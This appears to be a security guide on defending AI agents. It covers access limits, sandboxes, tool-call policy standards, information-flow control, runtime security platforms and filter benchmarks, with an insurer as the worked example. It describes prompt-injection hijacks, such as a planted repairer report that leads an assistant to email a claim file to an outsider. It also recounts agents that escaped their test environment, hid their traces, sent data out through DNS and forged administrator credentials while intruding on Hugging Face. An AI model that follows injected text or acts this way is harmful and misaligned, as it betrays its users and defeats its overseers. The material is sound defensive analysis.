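According to Trent's *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2026), the May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends this, along with starting agents on low-risk tasks. The guidance also calls for least privilege, and Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes its advice to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed".

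For the customer assistant, that could mean a token that gives read-only access to the logged-in customer's claims only and expires when the chat ends. If the repairer's report contained an instruction to fetch a stranger's file, the claims database would reject the request. This is probably the best protection for the money, because it needs no new software and doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. It works less well for an assistant that serves the insurer's own adjusters, who may need hundreds of different claims in a week.

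It is easy to let an agent keep access for too long within a session. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which covers the company's toolkit for controlling agents, describes an agent that receives an email token for one task and still holds it during a second task that doesn't involve email. Anyone who hijacks the agent during the second task can use the token to send email. The toolkit doesn't track or revoke such tokens, so Microsoft recommends issuing short-lived ones from a separate secrets manager. In October 2026, the company described controls that tighten an agent's access partway through a task. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) reports that an agent could lose the right to change data but still read it.

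Many companies seem far from being able to enforce such limits. Zuplo cites survey figures from the vendor Kiteworks, in which 63% of organisations couldn't hold agents to a stated purpose and 60% couldn't quickly stop one that misbehaved. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Standards for agent identity are also at an early stage, and NIST opened a project on them only in February 2026.

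### Sandboxes and network limits

The coding agent's command line can run almost anything, so a short list of permitted operations is impractical. The insurer can instead restrict where the commands run by using a sandbox, which is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that holds little besides a copy of the project. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, and programs inside can contact only the addresses on a network allowlist. If a malicious skill contained instructions to collect cloud keys and send them to an attacker, the agent would find no keys in the sandbox and would be unable to connect to the attacker's address.

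However, an agent could escape or send data out through any address on the allowlist. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July through the service that supplied them with software packages, and EchoLeak sent data out through an approved Microsoft service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a hijacked agent can put stolen data in a plausible message. The allowlist should therefore be short, and a service that only delivers files is safer than one that fetches addresses on request. A sandbox also doesn't stop flaws in the agent's legitimate output, so if the agent writes a security flaw into the insurer's code and a programmer accepts the change, the flaw ends up outside the sandbox.

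To permit one email and refuse another, the insurer needs a check that takes the contents of each tool call into account.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to find and call tools, has no built-in place for such a check. Developers have therefore put rules in system prompts, where a model may ignore them, or in each application's code, where a security team has trouble finding them. In June 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing the rules once and applying them to agents built with different software. It is still a public preview, so details may change.

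The company writes a manifest, a file that states which policy applies at which point. The software that runs the agent, called the host, pauses at each of these points and submits a description of what is about to happen. A separate program evaluates the policy and returns a verdict, which the host must carry out. There are eight points:

| Point | When the check runs | A rule the insurer might set |
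|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session begins | Refuse to start with an unapproved tool |
| `input` | When a request arrives | Run the injection filter on the customer's message |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the full prompt goes to the model | Remove bank details |
| `post_model_call` | After the model responds, before the host acts | Refuse a response that requests an unusual number of tool calls |
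| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Refuse email to anyone but the customer |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a tool's result enters the prompt | Remove other customers' names |
| `output` | Before the reply leaves the agent | Block claim numbers that belong to other customers |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Record which files the agent read |

At each point the policy receives its context in a standard form. If the hijacked assistant tried to send a claim file to the plumber, the context might look like this, in shortened form:

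```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "to": "office@plumber.example", "body": "Claim 4471 ..." }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "customer_email": "a.jones@mail.example",
    "ifc": { "source_labels": ["confidential"] }
  },
  "annotations": { "injection_filter": "no attack found" },
  "tool": { "name": "send_email", "clearance": "internal" }
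}
```

The `policy_target` is what is being checked, here the email's recipient and text. The `annotations` hold evidence from other tools. In this example a filter has missed the attack, but a policy that compares the recipient with the customer's address will still block the email. The `snapshot` holds the host's other information about the session, such as earlier tool calls or approvals.

The program that evaluates the policy keeps no memory between checks, so the same manifest and context, including any evidence from other tools, always produce the same verdict. This makes the rules easy to test, but it also means that an earlier tool call can't affect the verdict unless the host includes it in the snapshot.

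Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* documentation lists five verdicts. `allow` lets the action proceed, and `warn` does the same but records a warning. `deny` blocks the action. `escalate` sends it to an approval service, typically for a person to decide. `transform` gives the host a changed version to use instead, for example with an account number removed. The June announcement listed only the first four verdicts and treated changes to the action as an extra effect.

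### The email agent

Microsoft's main example is an email agent that must not write to outside recipients. The manifest attaches one policy to `pre_tool_call` to check the email tool's inputs. *Tutorial 55* runs three emails through a version of this policy. Addresses at example.com represent permitted recipients, and those at example.net represent outsiders.

The first email tells a permitted recipient that a case is ready. The verdict is `allow`, so the tool sends the email unchanged. The second goes to the same address but contains a tracking token. The verdict is `transform`, so the host sends a version with the token redacted. The third is addressed to a partner at example.net. The verdict is `deny`, so the email tool never runs. The result would be the same even if an attacker had convinced the model that the partner urgently needed the message.

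A company shouldn't copy the tutorial's policy unchanged. It allows everything by default and refuses only one outside domain, so an email to any other outside domain would go through. A company's policy should list the permitted recipients and refuse everyone else, and it has to check every field that can hold an address, including CC and BCC.

The insurer's customer assistant needs a different rule because its customers are outsiders. The host could include the customer's recorded address in the snapshot, and the policy could require the recipient to match it. The policy would then reject the plumber's address. But if the assistant also had a tool for updating contact details, an attacker could have it change the address and then send the file, and each call would look proper on its own. The insurer would have to withhold that tool from the assistant or have a person confirm each change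 of address.

### When the check itself fails

Policies can crash or refer to information that isn't there. Microsoft's specification requires the system to fail closed, which means that an error produces `deny`. In the tutorial's example, the manifest points to a field that doesn't exist, and the host refuses the email call. A reserved code marks the refusal as a fault, so staff can distinguish it from a real violation. The host must also block the action if the verdict is `escalate` and no approval service is available.

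Under this rule, a fault in the policy software can stop every agent that depends on it, but for an assistant that sends email, a delay is usually better than a leak.

Failing closed doesn't help if the check never runs. Microsoft warns in its list of known limitations, which predates the specification, that a developer can install the toolkit and forget to load any policies. At that time, the toolkit allowed every action by default, and a dashboard could still show the agent as "governed". For production, Microsoft recommends the toolkit's strict mode, which refuses any action that no rule explicitly permits. The insurer should also have each agent attempt a forbidden action after every update, because a refusal is better evidence that the check is running than a dashboard label.

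Evidence that such checks work better than written instructions comes mainly from Microsoft. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* reports an internal test in which agents broke policy in 26.67% of scenarios when the rules were only in the prompt, and in none when the toolkit enforced them. The 26.67% failure rate is a good reason not to rely on prompts, though it could represent as few as four failures in 15. The zero is roughly what one would expect, because a rule that forbids an action blocks it whenever the check runs. It doesn't measure how many harmful actions a company would fail to write a rule for, or how much legitimate work the rules would block.

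### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard, a separate project from Microsoft's specification, is also abbreviated ACS. It came out on 27 May 2026, six days before Microsoft's. In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, Montenegro (2026) traces it to Zenity, whose co-founder Bargury helped create it. By early September, its backers had donated it to the OWASP GenAI Security Project.

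The Agent Control Standard relies on hooks, which are points where the agent's software calls another program before it continues. Its launch announcement lists hooks for receiving input, calling a tool, moving from planning to execution, storing a memory, running code and starting another agent. At each hook, the host contacts a separate "guardian agent" and waits for its verdict. According to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), an account from a founding contributor, the host sends the tool, its inputs, the agent's identity and earlier turns of the conversation.

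The launch announcement gives three verdicts: allow, deny and modify. Fogel lists permit, deny, modify, ask and defer. The last two let someone else make the decision or let it be made later. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, apparently the project's forerunner, gives an example of modification. An agent requests every detail of every customer from a database, and the guardian changes the request to the names and ID numbers of at most 100 customers.

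OWASP's *Supported hooks*, from the same forerunner, also covers memory. The guardian can stop the agent from storing a note, or keep a note that is already stored from being retrieved into the prompt. The insurer could use both controls against the false delivery address that a hostile report plants in the assistant's memory. In OWASP's examples, many requests to the guardian include the agent's reasoning for the step. That reasoning may help an investigator, but a guardian shouldn't give it much weight, because a hijacked agent may repeat the attacker's story.

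In OWASP's examples, a "guardian agent" is a service that applies named policies, such as one on data protection, though the name suggests a second AI model. Fogel says each vendor decides how to build its own. If the guardian is a language model that reads the same hostile text as the agent, the attacker may be able to manipulate both. If it applies fixed rules, it has much the same strengths and weaknesses as Microsoft's specification.

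| | Agent Control Specification | Agent Control Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | OWASP GenAI Security Project, since 2026 |
| What returns the verdict | A policy program with no memory between checks | A separate guardian agent |
| Where it checks | Eight fixed points from startup to shutdown | Hooks that also cover memory, planning and the starting of other agents |
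| Verdicts | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | Permit, deny, modify, ask, defer |
| Also covers | Labels for sensitive data | Formats for activity logs and a live inventory of the agent's parts |

Montenegro takes the release of two incompatible standards at nearly the same time as evidence that the field will stay divided. Platform companies gave up little by sharing a format for calling tools, but control over what agents may do helps them keep customers. In June 2026 the OWASP standard's reference implementation was still on the roadmap, and major agent frameworks such as LangGraph and the Claude Agent SDK had no built-in support for the standard. Montenegro concedes that regulators could force a common format.

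The insurer can decide which recipients the assistant may write to without waiting to see which format prevails. That decision is most of the work, and it carries over to either format. Microsoft's version also accepts policies in Rego and Cedar, two existing policy languages, so the rules aren't tied to one vendor's format.

### Information-flow control

A fixed list of permitted tools does not account for what the agent has already read. Microsoft gives the example of a token for Slack, a workplace chat service. Using it to post a meeting summary is harmless, but the same call becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Information-flow control labels data, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each call that could do harm.

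A confidentiality label can be a list of the people allowed to read a piece of data x, written R(x). Anything the agent makes from x and y can go only to people who may read both, so its label is R(x) ∩ R(y). *Permitted flow*, a policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), then allows a call that sends data v to recipients P only if P ⊆ R(v), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader. For example, a claim file may be open to the customer and the adjuster, and a repair report to the customer, the adjuster and the plumber. A letter based on both documents may go to the customer or the adjuster, but the system would refuse to send it to the plumber, even if it contained no name or claim number that a text filter could spot.

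Another kind of label records whether data is trustworthy. Anything derived even partly from an untrusted source is labeled untrusted, and a policy can block it from influencing a payment or a change to a record.

The *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit supports a simple version of this. The host supplies the labels of the data the agent has used, the manifest gives each tool a clearance, and a policy compares the two. In the example above, the session is labeled "confidential" and the email tool is cleared only for "internal", so the policy can refuse the call. The host has to track what data the agent has used, which is harder than comparing labels.

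Labels accumulate as an agent works. After an hour, an adjuster's AI assistant may have read 20 claim files, and if the system treats everything the assistant writes as derived from all 20, it may not be allowed to send anything to anyone. If staff can remove a label whenever it gets in the way, the labels soon protect very little. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) identifies sound rules for relaxing labels as an open problem.

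### CaMeL and newer systems

One way to slow this accumulation is to keep the data away from the model that makes the plan. Debenedetti and colleagues did this in CaMeL (2025), building on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and describes how it works.

Suppose an adjuster asks an agent to email a customer a summary of the plumber's report. A planning model receives only this request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program to find the claim, fetch the report, summarise it, and send the summary to the customer's address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. To get the summary, it passes the report to a second model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the summary in a variable that the planning model never reads. An instruction hidden in the report therefore can't add a step to the plan.

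An attacker could still corrupt the data. If the adjuster had asked the agent to write to the address given in the report, the attacker could supply that address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks the tool, its inputs and their tags against a policy, then allows or denies the call. The insurer could set a policy that blocks messages to any address taken from a repairer's document. That policy couldn't prevent a false summary of the water damage from reaching the customer, because it would allow the call that sends the summary.

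Agents complete fewer tasks under these restrictions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL still looks worth using for an agent that can make payments. The drop in completed tasks could be larger in an office where people often ask an agent to deal with whatever is in their inbox, because the planning model can't write the steps without knowing what the messages say.

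*Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies another weakness. The plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and some features kept from the full language make it hard to prove, before a plan runs, that it will send data only where it is allowed to go. *CaMeLoT*, released in September 2026, adds temporal logic, a way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan in advance. An insurer, for example, might require an identity check before any payment.

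Other systems let one model read everything, then try to track how that information affects its actions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that registers sensitive records in advance, along with each record's owner and permitted recipients. As the agent works, the system lists every record the agent has encountered. It intercepts each outgoing call and compares the text with every record on the list, so it can catch a paraphrase or coded reference that a filter reading only the message would miss. But recognising a paraphrase takes judgement, so this step can make mistakes that CaMeL's tags avoid.

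*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested one such tracker, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios. In 40 of these, outside text affected what the agent did without passing directly into the action, and NeuroTaint caught 37. It also flagged 16 of 200 control scenarios, where it should have flagged nothing. Those 16 included all 14 scenarios in which several sources overlapped in topic. This suggests that an insurer may get false alarms, since the claim form, repair report and adjuster's notes all describe the same burst pipe.

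### Actions that no hook sees

A hook can check only the actions that pass through it. If the coding agent uses its command-line tool to run a script, a policy may check only one harmless-looking command while the script opens files and contacts dozens of addresses. An agent built into software bought from another company may have no hooks.

The usual response is to add limits beneath the application that runs the agent. Microsoft describes its toolkit as part of the application, and recommends adding containers, network rules and account permissions from the operating system or cloud service. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* argues for blocking unauthorised connections in the network, since this works even if an agent ignores its policy or never loaded one. Aviatrix sells network controls, but its argument is sound if the agent's traffic crosses a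 network that the insurer manages. Traffic from an agent on a supplier's servers doesn't cross that network, so the insurer has to limit what the account it gives that agent can do.

### Permitted tools, harmful results

Microsoft acknowledges in its list of limitations that its toolkit did not detect when a series of permitted actions together did harm. For example, an agent allowed to read the customer database and post to Slack can post the customer list to a public channel. Information-flow labels can prevent this particular leak if someone has labelled the database. Limiting the number of calls per session would at least reduce how much data leaks.

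Labels don't help when the harm isn't a leak. A hijacked assistant with permission to approve small repairs could approve a fraudulent one without breaking any rule on tools, recipients or labels. This may partly explain why some attacks still got past Progent in Ma and colleagues' tests. The insurer could cap the total value of repairs the assistant may approve in a day, which would limit the loss but not identify the fraud.

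Montenegro makes the deeper objection that a runtime check cannot establish whether a person meant to authorise each of an agent's actions, because no record of this exists. The person usually authorises a goal, such as "settle this claim", and the agent works out the actions. Narrower goals help, because "pay the plumber's invoice of 12 March, up to £400" leaves much less to interpretation. Montenegro recommends trying to reduce ungoverned activity without expecting to eliminate it, as shops do with theft.

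### Human approval

When no rule can settle whether to allow an action, the remaining control is to ask a person. This works badly when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. Suppose the coding agent asks a programmer's permission 100 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is hostile. The programmer would see a hostile request about once every 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. This suggests that the requests filter out little, though it doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests deserve approval.

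The most promising response is for agents to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox and had to ask only to go beyond it. Information-flow rules can also reduce requests in office work. If the system can establish that every recipient is allowed to read a message, nobody needs to approve sending it.

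The remaining requests should show the reviewer the facts of the action, taken from the tool call itself. The agent's own description isn't a safe substitute, because the SilentCall agents stole credentials without mentioning it in their replies. For an email, the reviewer needs the full address, the attachments, and the source of the address. An adjuster can answer "Send claim file 4471 to an address found in a repairer's report?", whereas "Allow the assistant to use email?" makes it easy to approve without checking. If nobody answers in time, the host should refuse the request.

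## What runtime security platforms do and how well they work

The insurer's customer assistant could by now have an injection filter, a policy check on each tool call and a queue for human approval, each with its own log. If a claim file leaked, staff would have to compare all three logs to find out why. A runtime security platform manages such controls together. It finds a company's AI systems, tests them with attacks before launch, enforces rules while they run and records events so that staff can respond. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings* defines the market similarly, but limits it to AI that companies develop themselves.

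One example is Prisma AIRS, from Palo Alto Networks. The company finished buying Protect AI in July 2025, and Swanson says merging Protect AI's products into Prisma AIRS took two and a half months. The company's *Prisma AIRS Overview* lists four components: a network intercept that inspects traffic, an API intercept that an application's code calls, a model scanner, and a red-teaming tool that attacks the customer's applications to find weaknesses. Palo Alto Networks now also offers an AI gateway and identity controls for agents.

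Cisco describes a similar range of features for its AI Defense platform, including automatic testing, filters on running applications and enforcement in the network. The platform also checks the requests and responses that agents exchange with tool servers. Cisco's *AI Supply Chain Risk Management* also lists scanning of model files and code repositories. These feature lists come from the makers and don't show how well the features work.

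No single open-source product seems to have the same range, so the insurer would have to combine several. It could use LiteLLM as the gateway, Prompt Guard 2 as the filter and Cisco's open-source scanner for tool servers. These parts cost little, but the insurer would have to connect test results, rules, alerts and response itself, and that integration is much of what the commercial platforms sell.

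### From a failed test to an alert

Swanson says Prisma AIRS runs a library of known attacks against an application and produces a scorecard. Customers use the scorecard to decide whether to launch the application, and then to write its runtime rules.

Suppose the insurer's testers hide an instruction in 50 invented repair reports, and in six cases the assistant emails claim details to an outside address. The insurer first fixes what it can in the design, for example by narrowing the assistant's access to claims. It then writes a rule that blocks any email if the session has read an outside document and the recipient isn't the customer on the claim.

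The rule should describe the action rather than the wording of the test, because a rule that looks for the testers' hidden sentence would pass the same test again but fail once an attacker rephrased the sentence.

Before enforcing the rule, the insurer runs it for a month in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. The records show that the assistant often copies the insurer's own surveyors on emails, so the team adds them to the permitted recipients. The team repeats the 50 attacks and then switches the rule on.

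Two months later the rule blocks a real email. The platform records the session, the document that entered the prompt, the full tool call and the version of the rule. One blocked email could be an ordinary mistake, so the platform queues it for review the next morning. When a second report from the same repairer triggers the rule that afternoon, the platform sends an urgent alert. A member of the security team revokes the assistant's token, finds every session that read that repairer's documents, and adds both reports to the test library.

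Investigators need records that keep a whole session together, because a list of separate prompts could show an email without the report that caused it. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security* describes views added in October 2025 that group activity by application and by conversation.

### Where a platform can sit

No single position shows everything an AI system does, so large platforms offer several.

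| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Delay | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Prompts, replies and tool traffic that pass through it | Agents on suppliers' servers; traffic it can't decrypt; actions within one machine | Scanning time and an extra network step | All AI traffic stops, or all of it passes unchecked |
| Code library | The text that the application submits, along with details such as the customer's identity | Any application whose programmers left it out | Scanning time, or none if scanning happens afterwards | Each application's code decides |
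| Agent hook | Proposed tool calls and their inputs | What a script does after it starts | Short for a fixed rule, longer if a model judges | The host should refuse the action |
| Browser | The AI services that staff open and the text they enter | Other browsers, phones and agents that run outside the browser | Small unless it holds text for scanning | Staff carry on unobserved |
| Device or cloud sensor | Programs, files, connections and use of accounts | Usually the prompt behind them | Little when it only records events | That machine or account goes unwatched |

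A network gateway can cover many applications without changes to their code, but it takes work to install. Gebala's *Prisma AIRS on Azure* describes a laboratory version that had to reroute and decrypt traffic before Prisma AIRS could inspect any prompts. Inspection is simpler at an AI gateway because applications send their model requests to it directly. Kong's *Prisma AI Runtime Security (AIRS) API Intercept* documents an AI gateway plug-in that scans prompts before they reach the model and responses before they reach the user.

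Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Security* promotes the platform by arguing that firewalls and device sensors miss prompts and tool calls. This is broadly true of their content, but a device sensor can still record a hijacked coding agent reading a key file and contacting an unfamiliar address, even without access to the prompt. The insurer would probably benefit most from hooks on its customer assistant and sensors on the machines that run its coding agent.

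The makers publish little about how much delay their products add. Swanson says developers accept "maybe" 100 milliseconds for security checks, though this is a seller's impression rather than a measurement. At 100 milliseconds per scan, an agent that calls a model 30 times and has every prompt and response scanned would spend six seconds on scanning. cdot65's *Prisma AIRS Overview*, an unofficial guide, describes an alternative in which the application submits text and collects the verdict later. This adds no delay but can't block anything, so the guide recommends it for audits and investigations.

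Applications that use the same scanning service can also respond in opposite ways when scanning isn't possible. According to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*, the gateway blocks requests when it can't reach Palo Alto Networks' service. The sample agent in cdot65's *Security with Prisma AIRS* skips all scanning but otherwise works normally if a key or profile name is missing, so a mistake in a settings file could switch off the protection without anyone noticing. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Runtime Firewall*, the service that redirects traffic to the firewall also stops doing so if its status data can't get through. The insurer should disconnect the scanner during a test and see what each application does.

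### What independent tests have measured

There are few independent tests of these products. The analyst firm KuppingerCole writes in *Beyond Benchmarks* that makers' claims are "rarely backed by reproducible testing". F5, which sells an AI filter, concedes in *Setting the standard* that the industry has no broadly accepted standard for such tests.

The most informative published comparison is *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026). Sendín and colleagues at the consultancy ML6 sent about 80,000 Dutch prompts to four commercial filters at or near their default settings. About 37% of the prompts were harmful, mostly attempts at prompt injection or getting around a policy.

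| Product | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.845 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 0.802 |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% | 0.700 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 0.453 |

The F1 score combines recall R, the share of attacks caught, with precision P, the share of flags that are correct: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Cisco scored higher than Google because it raised fewer false alarms; the two caught almost the same share of attacks. Sendín's biography mentions industry collaborations with Cisco, but the post doesn't say Cisco paid for the test.

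The scores also depend on how common attacks are. With 100 attacks among a million requests, Cisco's rates would produce about 84 correct alarms and 89,000 false ones. Some of the harmless test prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary customers might trigger fewer false alarms. The insurer would still have to measure the false alarm rate on its own messages before letting the filter block anyone.

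Cisco finished the whole set in about 10 minutes, an average of 7.5 milliseconds per prompt, and AWS finished in about two hours, an average of 90 milliseconds. These averages measure throughput under that setup's rate limits. If a service processes many prompts at once, each customer may wait much longer than the average.

Filters can rank differently when tested on a different set of attacks. *Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard on which the vendor GuardionAI ranks its own filter first, gives F1 scores of 0.43 for Azure's Prompt Shield, 0.19 for Google's Model Armor and 0.11 for AWS. This reverses the order in Sendín's test, where Google's filter beat Azure's. GuardionAI has an interest in low scores for its competitors, but even two neutral testers could disagree if one used blunt Dutch prompts and the other used subtle attacks hidden in documents.

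Testing laboratories have started to cover AI, mostly as an addition to older products. SecureIQLab tested 12 cloud services that protect websites and APIs, using 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. On prompt injection, nine of the 12 scored 100%, and the lowest scored 35%. On 1,452 ordinary harmless requests, four products raised no false alarms, and the worst raised 275 (18.9%).

The nine perfect scores are limited evidence of how well the products work. Every product faced the same attacks, and filters do much worse when attackers adapt. Only 35 of the harmless requests were meant for language models, so a filter that flagged none of those 35 could still have a false-positive rate of 8%.

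Some results come from vendor-commissioned tests. F5 hired SecureIQLab to test its AI filter against 19,679 attacks, and KuppingerCole reports a combined score of 98.36%. F5 also says its protection against AI attacks rose from 19% with its web firewall alone to 97% with the filter added. The second result is reasonable evidence that an ordinary web firewall isn't enough. Neither figure measures how many legitimate messages the filter would block.

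SecureIQLab also planned a broader, self-funded test of up to 20 AI security products. Its *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) announced 32 scenarios, including eight for false alarms, with results due in August. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), in the industry's registry, gives a publication date of 20 July, but no results seem to have appeared. NSS Labs, another laboratory, has published a method that covers evasion, tool calls and performance, but apparently no product results. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), a list of 17 products last updated on 20 November, marks laboratory results as pending.

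Device sensors have a longer testing history. In *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), AV-Comparatives tested 14 products against 50 multi-stage attacks, several of which it built with AI. Eleven products, including those from Elastic and Palo Alto Networks, passed the 92% threshold for certification. These results are evidence of how well the sensors stop intruders, but they don't show how well Prisma AIRS or any other AI filter works.

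A fair test of runtime security platforms would use documents and tool results as well as typed prompts, in the languages the customer uses. It would let attackers see refusals and try again. Testers would record whether the harmful action happened, such as an email being sent, and not only whether the prompt was blocked. They would also measure delay under normal load and disconnect each component to see how the platform fails. SecureIQLab's plan adds a useful penalty for products that block an attack without logging it, because staff can't investigate attacks they don't know about.

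The sample of harmless messages has to be large. If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless messages, we can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 messages with no false alarms. The insurer has that many real messages and could run them through a filter in record-only mode before it signs a contract.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

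When an attack gets past the filters, a company needs to detect it and then work out what happened. Hugging Face had to do both in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The company was using a language model to separate real problems from daily noise in its security signals, and the link between several signals revealed the intrusion.

The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that people had been slower to react than the software. OpenAI had a similar problem when its staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the agents continue. It would help the insurer to decide in advance which alerts allow the person on duty to stop an agent without asking anyone.

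Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed the first disclosure on 27 July. Its companion replay reports 17,613 recovered actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. Much of the evidence came from the attacking agents' logs. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents operated from a hijacked outside application, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Investigators matched the commands in those logs with records from Hugging Face's servers.

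Many of the agents' commands were split into pieces and encrypted. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to decode most of them. It also ran AI agents over the whole log to build a timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face had first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines solved that problem and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. The company recommends having a capable model tested and ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws the same lesson for response tools in general.

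An insurer without suitable hardware could arrange this with the firm it would call after a breach. The model also needs tight limits, because attackers' logs can contain instructions aimed at whatever reads them. It can analyze a read-only copy of the logs, and people should check its main conclusions against the original records.

The count of 17,613 covers only what Hugging Face could recover. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used public evidence to describe previously unknown behaviour. Some agents had tried to remove traces of their work, and some had sent data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A company should therefore copy its logs to a place that the machines that produce them can't alter, and its sensors should cover DNS lookups as well as web traffic.

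The Cloud Security Alliance lists signs that an attacker is an AI agent, including many parallel actions, repeated steps and invented details in logs. These signs may help investigators guess how fast an attack will spread, but they are less useful for detecting one in the first place, because ordinary automated software also repeats steps and runs many actions in parallel.

Cleaning up after agents can be difficult too. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created in its software-package service and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. The day before, agents running a different model had found key material that earlier agents had left in the service's cache and used it to create a new administrator credential. Deleting the accounts wouldn't have prevented this, because anyone with the signing key could create valid credentials without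 an existing account. Responders also have to replace the keys and search shared storage for copies.

### Elastic's rules for the same attack

Elastic, which sells device sensors and a system for analysing logs, later compared public accounts of the intrusion with its own detection rules. It argues mainly that the agents used familiar methods, so rules about suspicious behaviour still apply when the attacker is an AI.

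The intrusion began with hostile datasets that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. In one method, a dataset made the processing program run the agents' commands. Elastic recommends an alert when such a program starts a command line or a download tool, which it seldom needs to do. After the initial break-in, the agents collected credentials and contacted outside services, so other rules detect access to credential files and connections to unusual destinations.

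An earlier method would have escaped a rule about new programs because it didn't start any. A dataset file made the processing program read files on its own server and return their contents, including secrets. The defender would need a rule about which files the program may read. Even then, the activity would appear under the program's legitimate account, which Elastic warns is common in attacks of this kind.

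Elastic also advises against exempting everything that an approved AI agent starts. This is sensible for the insurer's coding agent, which may legitimately run hundreds of commands a day. An exemption would keep the alerts manageable but would also hide malicious commands if the agent were hijacked. Rules that flag specific results, such as a copied key or a new program set to run at startup, produce fewer alerts than rules that flag every command.

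However, Elastic made its mapping after the attack, from public descriptions, and it sells the rules. It doesn't claim that the rules would have caught every version of what the agents tried. It didn't replay the intrusion to see how many stages the rules would detect, or measure how many false alarms they would raise on a normal day. OpenAI's evidence is slightly stronger because it ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI reports that the reviewer would have flagged many dangerous actions, but this was also a test done in hindsight by the product's maker.

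The intrusion offers better evidence for a simple control, a list of permitted addresses. Elastic notes that the agents first tried to make Hugging Face's dataset service fetch cloud credentials from an internal address, and the list blocked them. The agents then found another way in, but the list had stopped a capable attacker's first attempt without needing to recognise it as an attack.

### The gateway as a target

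The malicious LiteLLM releases in March showed that attackers are interested in gateways. A gateway that carries every prompt could expose customers' medical details and unreleased source code, as well as the provider keys.

OpenAI's package service, though not an AI gateway, is the closest documented example of a shared intermediary failing. Many research workloads connected to it with the same credential. In June, agents used a flaw to turn that credential into administrator access, and they controlled the service until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. Days later, the agents got out through the same software, which was supposed to limit their access to the outside world.

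If a network gateway decrypts traffic, the company's machines must trust the certificates it creates. Anyone who steals the gateway's signing key may then be able to impersonate other websites to those machines.

Still, without a gateway the insurer might have copies of its provider keys in 40 applications, some of which nobody maintains. A gateway lets the insurer give each application its own limited key and cut off a hijacked assistant without changing the others. It also makes it easier to notice when one application suddenly spends ten times its usual amount. A gateway seems worth having, provided that taking over one application doesn't give an attacker control of the gateway and that administrators reach it by a separate route.

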